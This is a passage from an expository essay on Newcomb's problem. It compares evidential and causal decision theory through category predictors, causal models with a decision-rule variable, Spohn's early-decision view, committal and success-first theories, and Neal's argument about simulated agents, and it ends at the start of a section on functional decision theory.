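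Shafir and Tversky also proposed an explanation of why people take one box. In their Prisoner's Dilemma games, many players competed when they knew what the other player had done, whether that player had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", in which uncertain people act as if their choice could affect something already settled, even if they don't believe that it can. Neal suspects that many people take one box for the same reason. That may well be true, but the experiment can't show that they are being irrational. Someone who deliberately followed EDT would behave the same way, since her choice is evidence about what the other player did only as long as she doesn't already know.

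### One prediction for everybody

Neal argues that people should take both boxes against a category predictor, starting from a simpler case. In his *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves everyone's opaque box empty if most would take both. Participants know that the majority makes up a proportion R of the population, but not which choice the majority makes. The proportion of one-boxers, q, is therefore either R or 1 − R.

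A participant who has no other information gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she considers herself typical, she will think that she takes one box with probability R if q = R, and with probability 1 − R if q = 1 − R. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the million, given that she takes one box:

Pr(q = R | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

By the same calculation, the box is empty with probability R given that she takes both. She therefore meets the belief requirement even though the predictor has not examined her, so EDT and CDT disagree as before.

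Their winnings, however, look quite different from those in the usual story. At R = 0.8:

| | 80% take one box | 20% take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Each one-boxer receives | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Each two-boxer receives | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each population, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Yet each two-boxer is 80% confident that she will get only $1,000, and each one-boxer is 80% confident that she will get $1 million. Both reason correctly, because each treats her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. Neal concludes that nobody can ask the two-boxers here why they aren't rich, since they are always richer than the one-boxers around them.

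A one-boxer could reply by considering two populations of 1,000 people together, one where the box is full and one where it is empty. Of the 1,000 one-boxers, 800 received a million and 200 received nothing, an average of $800,000. Of the 1,000 two-boxers, 200 received $1,001,000 and 800 received $1,000, an average of $201,000. One-boxers are richer on average because most of them live where the box is full. The impersonal problem therefore does not refute the argument from their wealth. But it does show that the wealth comes from the population a person lives in, and no individual's choice made a noticeable difference to which population that was.

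### Whether the winnings show who chose well

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers reply, "You could have done better." Each side can accept the facts the other appeals to. In the dialogue that opens Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer Erica agrees that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose rightly. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, traced the disagreement to different ways of describing the decision. One-boxers think they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think they have no choice about whether the million is there.

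The category predictor makes it possible to see exactly who gets rich. With the shares and rates used earlier, average winnings are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers do better by $1,000. Members of the second category always find a full box, including the 90 who take both. Overall, one-boxers do far better, because 73% of them belong to that category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. The smoking lesion case has the same pattern. Non-smokers live longer on average because fewer of them have the lesion, but nobody thinks this shows that they chose well.

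Two-boxers conclude that the overall comparison is unfair. Wells writes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that people can do well because of their opportunities or because of their decisions. Someone facing an empty box can win at most $1,000, so her small winnings don't show that she chose badly. Among people with the same opportunities, two-boxers always win more.

Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must be between people with equal opportunities, but he defines opportunities differently. As Spencer sets out Ahmed's definitions, an agent has a *C-opportunity* (causal) for a prize if, roughly, she wins it through what she does, or would have had a real chance of winning it if she had acted otherwise. She has an *E-opportunity* (evidential) if her confidence that she will get the prize varies with what she currently intends to do. Everyone who faces an imperfect but reliable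 predictor has the same E-opportunities, because each of them becomes more confident of getting the million as she leans towards taking one box. By this standard, comparing all participants is fair, and one-boxers do better.

Spencer objects that we could improve people's E-opportunities just by deceiving them. If poor people cannot become rich by working hard, convincing them that they can would give them an E-opportunity to become rich but no real opportunity. He also finds it obvious that an agent choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 has better opportunities than one choosing between nothing and $1,000. That seems right in the ordinary sense of "opportunities", but Ahmed could give up the word and say that the fair comparison is between people who had the same evidence when they chose. It is hard to see how either side could then defend its comparison without assuming its own theory.

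Others have also tried to break the tie. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) uses a type of example from the free will debate, in which a person acts on her own decision, but an unused device would have forced the same act if she had been about to choose differently. He argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of how such devices deprive people of opportunities cannot use the opportunity reply against one-boxers. Wells claims to have found a problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT who had the same opportunities. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed answers that Wells's example can be read as any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in all of them.

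One-boxers can also dispute "You could have done better." Viger and colleagues deny that a one-boxer who won the million would have received $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the shot, but a golfer who plans to stop short will hit the ball badly. Similarly, they argue that a rational person's choice has to cohere with the state of mind the predictor examined. Her psychology is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and if she had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too.

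This isn't convincing against the category predictor. A one-boxer in the second category who had taken both boxes would still have been in that category and would have found the million, just as 90 others did. A common cause also links smoking to cancer in Susan's case, where it gives her no reason to abstain. The golf analogy fits better if the predictor can follow the reasoning that leads to the choice, which is what Viger and colleagues have in mind, but a predictor that looks only at height and education doesn't do this.

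### Paying to learn what the predictor knew

Pollock (2010), in *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem*, tried to settle the matter by asking how the prediction works. In a story that Neal retells, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. Before choosing, the agent can take a genetic test that would reveal her variant and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that, once she has taken the test, she should take both boxes, whatever the result. He infers that she should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste of money.

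The inference resembles the *sure-thing principle*, according to which someone who would prefer one act to another no matter what she learned should prefer it before she learns anything. Shafir and Tversky thought this reasoning decisive. They wrote that if the predictor is simply an excellent judge of character, there is no reason to take just one box.

Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Before the agent takes it, her choice is a sign of what the box contains, but afterwards it is not, since she already knows. He sees nothing wrong with different acts being rational before and after. Insisting that the change makes no difference because her choice has no causal influence at either time assumes that only causal influence matters, which EDT denies.

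The exam case supports him on this point, because the student would prefer not to study whichever result she learned, but she should study. Like dominance reasoning, the sure-thing principle must be restricted to states independent of the act. Pollock's argument cannot persuade someone who thinks this independence must be probabilistic.

EDT can have the awkward consequence here that the agent pays $500 for a test whose result will not affect her choice. Suppose the test comes as a surprise after the prediction, so the predictor did not allow for it. If the agent buys it, she will take both boxes whatever the result, and so receive $1,000 more than she would by taking one. If buying the test is as good a sign of the one-box variant as taking one box would be, EDT values buying it at $500 more than taking one box straight away. Yet she could have taken both boxes without paying for the test.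 In Neal's story of a lesion that affects people's decision rules, a follower of EDT would pay to learn whether she had the lesion and then smoke in either case, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Ahmed has a consistent answer, that taking both boxes without the test would have been worse news. Still, many people who would take one box may be reluctant to pay for the test.

Pollock also had to explain how much a two-boxer should expect to receive. He first supposed that the gene affects only people's initial leanings, and that anyone who reasons the problem through will take both boxes, whichever variant they have. If the variants are equally common, such a person receives $501,000 on average, so she does not expect to leave with only $1,000. Neal objects that she then fails the belief requirement, and that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. Pollock later considered a property that would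 determine even careful choices, and said that people would then not really be choosing. Neal finds this strange, because if the property determines their choices, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

Neal thinks the single gene causes some of the confusion, because nobody believes one gene determines such a choice. He prefers an example set in a town whose inhabitants descend from Norwegian and Italian settlers. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*, while the Italians are mostly Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*. They differ in countless other ways, some of which may affect how they think about boxes. The predictor is right 80% of the time. Participants do not know how it works, but it might use church membership lists, library loans, restaurant bills or bowling scores.

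A participant reaching for both boxes should be 80% confident that the opaque one is empty. She would not know why, because the link might run through her religion, her reading, her relatives or something she has never thought of. Neal argues that, whatever the link is, if she knew it she would see that she should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they cannot imagine all the possible links, whereas the lesion case has only two possibilities to consider. Ahmed's reply also applies to the town, because the participant's choice is a sign of the contents only while she is ignorant of the links. But the town makes it harder to believe that she has any control over the prediction. If she changed her mind at the last moment, her library record and bowling scores would stay the same, and so would the prediction based on them.

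## When the prediction responds to the agent's way of deciding

If someone in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians had learned a different decision theory the week before, her library loans and bowling scores would have been the same, and so would the prediction. A predictor that studied how she reasons might have noticed the change and predicted that she would take one box if she followed EDT and two if she followed CDT. Her winnings would then depend on her way of deciding as well as on her act, although her act would still not affect the contents of the box.

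A causal graph can't distinguish these two predictors if its only node for the agent is her act. Adding a node for a disposition that causes both the act and the prediction is not enough, because "disposition" covers her upbringing and height as well as the way she reasons. An intervention on the act cuts it off from all of these. To work out what would happen if she decided differently, we need a separate node for her decision rule.

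### A model with a decision rule variable

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds such a model. Each variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and an error term. The arrows for Newcomb's problem are:

```
background → rule, beliefs, prediction, act
rule       → beliefs, prediction, act
beliefs    → act
prediction → winnings
act        → winnings
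```

The background consists of whatever the predictor uses apart from the rule, such as age, sex and education. The beliefs are the agent's understanding of the problem, which Sjölander assumes is accurate. The graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first, and none from the prediction to the act, because the agent doesn't know the prediction. It has an arrow from the rule to the prediction only if the predictor observes something that the rule affects. Sjölander's examples are eye movements, body language and neural activity.

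Sjölander then takes the position of a policymaker who can influence how people decide, for instance through education, and wants to maximize their average winnings. Sjölander calculates these winnings under an intervention that sets the rule to the same theory for everybody. The intervention removes the arrow from the background to the rule but keeps the arrow from the rule to the prediction.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. For a theory d, let a(d) be the probability that people take both boxes when everyone follows d, and let q(d) be the probability that the predictor expects them to. Average winnings are then

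W(d) = x × a(d) + z × (1 − q(d)).

Followers of CDT always take both boxes. Followers of EDT always take one, provided the predictor has been accurate enough for EDT to recommend it. Therefore

W(CDT) = x + z × (1 − q(CDT))

W(EDT) = z × (1 − q(EDT)).

Now let Δ = q(CDT) − q(EDT). This is the amount by which switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two boxes. Subtracting one line from the other gives

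W(CDT) − W(EDT) = x − zΔ.

CDT earns more exactly when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

EDT's threshold for recommending one box is also x/z, but EDT applies it to the difference in forecasts between people who actually chose differently. Those people may also differ in age, education and much else, whereas Δ measures the difference for the same people under different rules.

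### Two predictors with the same record

A simple example shows how far apart these quantities can be. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two equal groups, and the predictor forecasts by group alone:

| | Take one box | Take both | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (500 people) | 450 | 50 | One box |
| Second group (500 people) | 50 | 450 | Both |

The predictor is right about 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.9. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Suppose that a teacher had converted everybody to the same theory before the predictor filled the boxes. Group membership would not have changed, so the forecasts would have been the same and half of the boxes would still be full, which means Δ is zero. Average winnings would be $500,000 if everybody followed EDT and $501,000 if everybody followed CDT. In both cases the predictor would be right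 only half the time.

Compare a predictor that detects which theory a person follows and makes a mistake in 10% of cases, whichever theory it is. In a population where half follow each theory, its record is also 90% for one-boxers and 90% for two-boxers. But it would continue to be right 90% of the time if everybody changed to the same theory:

| | Forecasts by group | Detects the rule |
|---|---|---|
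| Accuracy so far | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Δ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average if all follow EDT | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Average if all follow CDT | $501,000 | $101,000 |

The track record therefore doesn't show how the predictions would respond to a change of rule. To find out, we would have to know how the predictor works, or change people's rules and observe what it forecasts. EDT would earn more even if the predictions responded only slightly. If the predictor detected the rule of one participant in a hundred and forecast by group for the rest, Δ would be 0.008, and followers of EDT would earn $7,000 more on average than followers of CDT. CDT would earn more only if the predictor detected the rule of fewer than one participant in 800.

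Δ can also depend on how many people change. The category predictor discussed earlier uses surveys to learn how often the members of each category take one box. If a teacher converted the whole population and the predictor then repeated its survey, it would forecast the new choice for everyone. Each person would receive $1,000,000 if the population had been converted to EDT, and $1,000 if it had been converted to CDT. But a single person who changed her rule would hardly alter the survey, so her change would make almost no difference to what she found in the box. Sjölander's model leaves this effect out because it treats agents as independent of one another. A policymaker facing such a predictor would have good reason to teach EDT, although no individual would gain by being the only one to learn it.

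### Rating rules and rating acts

The calculation evaluates rules that people adopt before the prediction, so even a large Δ doesn't show that someone facing the boxes should take only one. Suppose everyone has learned EDT and the predictor detects this with 90% accuracy. Nine in ten boxes are then full, but every participant would still leave with $1,000 more if she took both. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still agree that it was wise to teach people EDT.

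Sjölander favours *personal decision theory*, which advises an agent to choose the act that maximises her own expected winnings. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, uses the population's average winnings instead. Sjölander proves that if people's beliefs are accurate, and this rule affects their welfare only through their acts, no other rule does better on average. In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because this gives every individual $1,000 more than taking one. But if Δ is above 0.001, its followers earn less on average than followers of EDT, because the rule also affects their winnings through the prediction.

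The best rule by this standard may even be one that nobody defends as rational. Sjölander also considers rules that choose at random. Suppose that the predictor knows how the agent will randomise and forecasts whichever act is more probable. Taking both boxes with probability 0.49 would then ensure a full box and an average of $1,000,490. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, but a rule can still earn more than its rivals by influencing the forecast, even if some of the acts it selects earn less than the alternatives available at the time.

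It also matters when the agent adopts the rule. Someone who first becomes convinced of EDT while looking at the boxes can't have influenced the prediction by becoming convinced. For her Δ is zero, whatever it is for people who adopted the theory before the prediction. Anyone who argues for taking one box because the rule influences the prediction must therefore explain why her way of deciding counts as settled before the prediction.

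### Placing the decision before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, offers such an explanation. Spohn had argued for taking both boxes since 1976. He still defends CDT, but now argues that a causal decision theorist should take only one. In Spohn's view, decision theorists have confused the act with the decision. The act is reaching for one box or two, and the decision is the state of mind (beliefs, desires and an intention) that causes it. A *reflexive* model gives the decision its own node, so the decision can have effects other than the act.

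The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, makes the idea easier to see. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if by midnight she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The scientist checks her intention with a brain scanner and pays her if the scan shows it, whether or not she then drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, it seems that she can't form the intention.

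Spohn replies that this assumes a decision at noon. If she decides before midnight, one decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. Her options are then to drink and gain $10,000 or to not drink and gain nothing, and the money outweighs a few hours of sickness. She should therefore decide to drink, and at noon she should drink without reconsidering, since Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided.

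Newcomb's problem can have either structure:

```
Late decision:    prediction ← earlier cause → decision → act
Early decision:   prediction ← decision → act
```

The upper graph is Ellery Eells's. Spohn accepts that it supports taking both boxes, because an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. In the lower graph, the decision influences the prediction. If the predictor reads decisions with an accuracy of 0.9, deciding on one box has an expected value of 900,000 and deciding on both has an expected value of 101,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, but here they are based on the decision's causal effects.

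Spohn uses the same distinction to keep CDT's advice about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire should smoke. Spohn then imagines that the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. On Spohn's view, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. That advice is sound only for someone who can still avoid acquiring the desire, because giving up cigarettes would not undo the effects of a desire the person already has. The example therefore supports one-boxing only if the agent in Newcomb's problem resembles the person who can still avoid the desire.

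Spohn faces a technical difficulty in turning the reflexive model back into an ordinary one, without a node for the decision. Removing a common cause from a graph normally leaves an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, which here would run from the prediction to the act. Treating the act as an intervention would then delete the arrow, and the theory would again recommend taking both boxes. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, against the order of time. The arrow records that the missing decision influences both, and does not represent backward causation. Spohn's reason is that a side effect of the decision should count equally whether it happens before or after the act. This is reasonable if the agent is still making the decision. If she made it yesterday, the arrow represents an influence she no longer has.

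### Reconsidering after the prediction

Neal objects that a person can return to a question she has already considered and reach a different conclusion. In Neal's description of Newcomb's problem, the participant has pencil and paper and plenty of time after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she is free to change her mind. Neal uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which does not require indeterminism. Spohn's decided agent has given up this freedom, so it is unclear whether she faces the same problem.

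Nobody in Newcomb's problem asks for an early decision, as the scientist does in the toxin puzzle, and many participants hear of the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn answers that someone who starts deliberating late may discover that she was committed to one box all along, simply by being rational. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and they may have commitments of the same kind. Spohn admits that this could be the weak part of the account. The comparison with beliefs makes unnoticed commitments believable. But almost everyone can say without reflection whether there are polar bears in Africa, whereas philosophers, including Spohn, have changed sides on Newcomb's problem after years of thought.

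Viger and colleagues try to repair this weakness by treating a decision as a process that starts before the prediction and ends with the act. Spohn's common cause is then the first stage, and the agent may change her mind several times along the way. They consider a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor must be convinced too, and then takes both. In their view, such a plan leaves signs that the predictor can detect, so her last-minute change of mind would be predictable and the opaque box would be empty. They think the predictor would be right 99% of the time even if everybody tried this.

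That is a good reply to someone who hopes to outwit the predictor, but two-boxers don't need to hope for that, as Nozick explained to the letter-writers. Also, if some earlier trait causes both her change of heart and the prediction of it, the correct graph is the one with a late decision, and Spohn agrees that a causal theorist should take both boxes in that case. Viger and his co-authors also accept that a friend who took the player's place at the last minute should take both, because nobody had predicted the friend's choice. But the friend would face the same boxes as the player, with the same contents. Viger and his co-authors treat the two differently because the player's psychology helped to determine those contents, but it did so before she had to choose.

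A predictor could read the agent's final decision if it acted late enough. Neal mentions a proposal to use brain signals that precede conscious awareness of a decision by 350 to 400 milliseconds. The decision would then cause both the act and the prediction, as Spohn requires. But Neal finds it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between the prediction and the choice, because the agent would have no time to think once the boxes were full or empty. Such a predictor makes Spohn's model correct by removing this time to think, which is what makes the two theories conflict. It also removes the need to explain how a commitment could survive later reflection.

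### Binding oneself in advance

Nobody disputes that an agent should commit herself to taking only one box if she can do so before the prediction and the predictor will take her commitment into account. CDT also recommends this, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. It is harder to say whether an agent who has made no such commitment should take only one box anyway.

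In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) discusses *binding*, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan. Binding can be valuable even without a predictor. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She enjoys each piece, but God will expel her from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting one more piece never changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so both CDT and EDT advise her to accept every piece, and she loses Eden. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after the hundredth piece, she would have nearly all of the apple and keep Eden.

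Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve lacks a useful ability, and that the theories are not at fault. Meacham disagrees. Giving her the power to bind herself adds options and so produces a different decision problem, and success in that problem doesn't excuse a theory for its advice in the original one. A theory could instead recommend the act she would have bound herself to. Meacham calls this *committal decision theory*. Take the agent's initial credences, those she had before learning anything about her present situation. For each strategy that assigns an act to every possible decision problem, calculate

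Σ ic(w : S) × u(w),

where ic(w : S) is her initial credence in world w on the supposition that she follows strategy S, u(w) is the utility of that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. She needs no willpower or foresight, and she need not have made any actual commitment.

The colon leaves open whether the supposition is causal or evidential, and neither reading gives everything that a friend of the mixed view would want. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the theory must use the causal reading if Susan is to smoke. On that reading, its advice about the boxes depends on whether the prediction still lies ahead. Let t be the agent's initial credence that it does, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. A strategy of taking one box gains the million if the prediction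 is still to come and otherwise just forgoes $1,000, so its advantage over taking both is

t × 1,000,000 − 1,000.

Taking one box is better only if t is above 0.001. Greene doubts that someone without any evidence could have a definite credence about where she is in time. The evidential reading avoids this difficulty, but it recommends taking one box even when the agent can see $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. Meacham admits that this is counterintuitive.

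Older proposals have trouble with timing as well. David Gauthier held that an agent should follow the plan that was once best for her. As Greene notes, planning to take one box is best before the prediction and planning to take both is best afterwards, and Gauthier didn't specify when to evaluate the plans. Edward McClennen linked the plan to a resolution the agent has actually made, which doesn't help a participant who learns of the predictor only when she sees the boxes. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might do better, because it refers to the output of a decision procedure rather than to a moment before the prediction.

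### Success as a standard for theories

Greene defends a more general principle behind these proposals, that a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do. This principle was inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. In one example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Traditional game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so players guided by it would match half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that it is rational for the players to follow the best rule they can find, whatever its theoretical justification.

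Greene thinks decision theorists should work like scientists testing a drug, but with thought experiments instead of trials. The experimenter imagines a population whose credences match the objective chances, so that false beliefs can't affect the results, and compares average outcomes. The result depends on what she varies. If she varies the act and holds the prediction constant, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. But agents whose theories recommend one box earn more if she varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond. Greene therefore sees the dispute over Newcomb's problem as one about what to vary, and prefers to vary theories. Greene argues that it would be odd if agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck did worse because they were more rational.

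The same test recommends smoking. Changing Susan's decision theory would affect whether she enjoys cigarettes but not whether she has the lesion. This holds even in Neal's story, where the lesion inclines people to a decision rule, because the lesion influences the rule and not the other way around. Sjölander likewise finds that CDT does at least as well as EDT in the lesion case if people's beliefs are accurate, even if the lesion influences the rule, because the rule affects welfare only through the act. The test can justify both smoking and taking one box without relying on self-knowledge.

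The test can support one-boxing only if the prediction responds to the agent's decision theory. Greene takes this to follow from the predictor's accuracy, which he defines as a high chance of forecasting whatever act occurs. But the predictor that forecasts by group meets that definition in its original population, and CDT still earns $1,000 more than EDT when everybody adopts the same theory. Greene also discusses a case where the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, so her theory can't have influenced it. He says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her way of deciding. The test therefore doesn't support one-boxing against reliable predictors in general.

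EDT is not more successful in general either. If both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and CDT take both and usually find no million, whereas people who would take one box whatever they saw usually find it. Meacham also describes a case by Arntzenius in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A bet on the Red Sox wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose, so EDT always recommends it. Followers of EDT can expect to lose $7 over the series, while followers of CDT, who bet on the Yankees, can expect to gain $7.

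### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Two-boxers answer the argument from success with Gibbard and Harper's remark that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally. The answer depends on the earlier point that two-boxers never had a chance to get the million.

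Greene replies that the predictor pays people whom it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and isn't looking for irrationality. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, their deaths would be no objection to the theory, just as poisoning the patients who receive a flu treatment wouldn't make the treatment ineffective. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, doesn't target people for following CDT. Greene is right about how the predictor selects people, but two-boxers need to claim only that the act it rewards is in fact irrational. Greene grants that someone who rates acts by their effects can consistently say so.

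One-boxers may not have to accept the answer. Lewis tried to show that, on any view of rationality, a predictor could arrange for the irrational to be rich. He imagined a predictor who announced that it would reward whichever choice EDT counted as irrational. But the announcement would make that choice good news, so EDT would then count it as rational, and the story contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that his attempt had failed and called the result a standoff, since a follower of EDT can't expect to be poor for choosing rationally the way a follower of CDT can.

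Some two-boxers have looked for a measure of success that doesn't depend on what the predictor put in the box. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. On this measure, a one-boxer gets no credit for having had more money in front of her. Viger and his co-authors reject this kind of defence. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, they argue, it is rational to do whatever reliably achieves that, even if CDT calls it irrational. But against a predictor that detects rules, an agent reliably gets the million if, when the predictor examines her, she is someone who will take one box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking one still shows that she was probably such a person, but only taking both would add to what she gets.

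## Predictors that simulate the agent

An agent who is certain that the predictor has already filled the boxes knows that her choice can't affect the contents. But if the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of her, she might be the simulation, so she can't be certain that the boxes are already filled. Neal argues that any near-perfect predictor would have to work this way, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. FDT gives the same advice without depending on her uncertainty about which of the two she is, but it relies on a kind of supposition that nobody has fully explained.

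### Why near-perfect prediction takes a simulation

The category predictor that Neal described improves at first as it learns more facts about each participant. But once those facts include the strengths of her individual synapses, no earlier participant resembles her closely enough for statistics to help. To be right with probability 0.9999, the predictor would have to calculate what her brain will do. It would also have to simulate the room, because her choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to her or whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

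If a philosopher has defended taking both boxes in print for thirty years, the predictor only has to read her papers. But the philosopher can also work out the prediction beforehand, as Cassandra's philosophy student could have done. Newcomb's problem arises for people who don't yet know what they will do, and they are the hard ones to predict.

Nobody knows whether a good enough simulation of a person is possible. Under classical physics, a predictor could measure a brain to any precision. The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but a rough copy might be enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal guesses that such a simulation is possible in principle, though for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original.

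### If the agent might be the simulation

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of someone deliberating is conscious and has almost the same thoughts as that person. Neither the person nor the simulation can tell which one they are. Lewis wrote in 1979 that simulation is the ideal method of prediction, and imagined a replica of himself deciding whether to take the thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others never considered that the person deciding might be the replica.

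If the agent is the real participant, her choice determines which boxes she takes. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box. That effect is ordinary causation running forward in time, so a CDT calculation has to include it.

The calculation also depends on what the simulation wants. It will presumably end soon after choosing and will never spend any money. If the agent would not care about the participant in that case, she can ignore the possibility, and CDT and EDT disagree as before. Neal assumes instead that she wants the participant to get the money, whichever of the two she is. The participant then receives:

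| | Agent is real, box full | Agent is real, box empty | Agent is simulated, participant takes one | Agent is simulated, participant takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Neither act dominates. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated. With s for her probability of being the simulation,

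U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000.

The difference is zero at s = 1/1001, and CDT recommends taking one box when s is higher. Neal takes s to be one half, which gives taking one box an advantage of 499,500. The threshold is almost the same as the earlier one for an agent who suspects that her choice affects the contents. The simulation gives her a reason for this suspicion that doesn't involve backward causation.

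This calculation compares only the effects of the agent's own choice, so the accuracy R doesn't appear in it. EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what her counterpart chooses, and favors taking one box by 999,000R. CDT and EDT therefore agree about what to do, and Neal concludes that a near-perfect predictor can't help anyone decide between them.

### When the predictor runs several simulations

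A predictor that can't measure a brain exactly might run several simulations with random variations and forecast whatever most of them choose. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose that the participant and every simulation deliberately randomise, each taking one box with probability p, and that the predictor doesn't penalise this as Nozick's does. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

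q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the participant's average winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). They are highest when p is about 0.99983, where they exceed $1,000,000 by eight cents.

The gain is trivial, but it shows that always taking one box isn't quite the best policy. A simulation's choice changes the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The agent has a 3/4 probability of being one of the simulations and a 1/4 probability of being the participant, so

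U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000.

If the others were certain to take one box, she would get $250 more by taking both. But if they all reasoned this way, the box would be empty. At p = 0.99983 the two terms are equal, so she won't regret either choice her randomising produces.

The terms are also equal when p is about 0.00017, and below that taking both boxes has the higher value. An agent who is convinced that her copies will take both boxes therefore has a causal reason to take both too, although the participant then gets only $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because its choice always determines the forecast.

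### Testing the assumptions

The threshold for s is so low that Neal's assumptions can be quite doubtful without changing the advice. Suppose the agent gives functionalism a probability of only 1%, and would think herself equally likely to be real or simulated if it were true. Then s is 0.005, about five times the threshold. She can ignore the possibility that she is simulated only if she is more than 99.8% confident that the simulation isn't conscious. For the same reason, it matters little exactly how she divides her credence between being real and being simulated.

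Her concern for the participant can also be weak. If s is one half, she should take one box as long as she would, as the simulation, value a dollar for the participant at least a thousandth as much as a dollar for herself. Neal doubts that having no concern for the participant is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. But she could reply that her future self will remember her present thoughts, whereas the participant will remember none of the simulation's, which would make her indifference ungenerous but coherent.

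Philosophers call something a *zombie* if it behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Neal allows that the simulation might be a zombie. The agent would know that she is not one, so in his view she should treat the prediction like a prediction based on categories and take both boxes. That follows from CDT. But a zombie simulation would go through the same steps, including "I am not a zombie", and would also take both boxes. Oddly, the rational choice would then depend on whether a computer has experiences, even though the forecasts and payments would be the same either way.

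A two-boxer can also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the agent knows the boxes have been filled. Neal accepts this as a reasonable reading. Anyone who adopts it should conclude that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible, and should then give little weight to the intuition that taking one box must be right at R = 0.9999. This weakens one argument for EDT, but not for people who would take one box at R = 0.9 or who think a predictor could be nearly perfect without creating a second mind.

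### Choosing the output of a procedure

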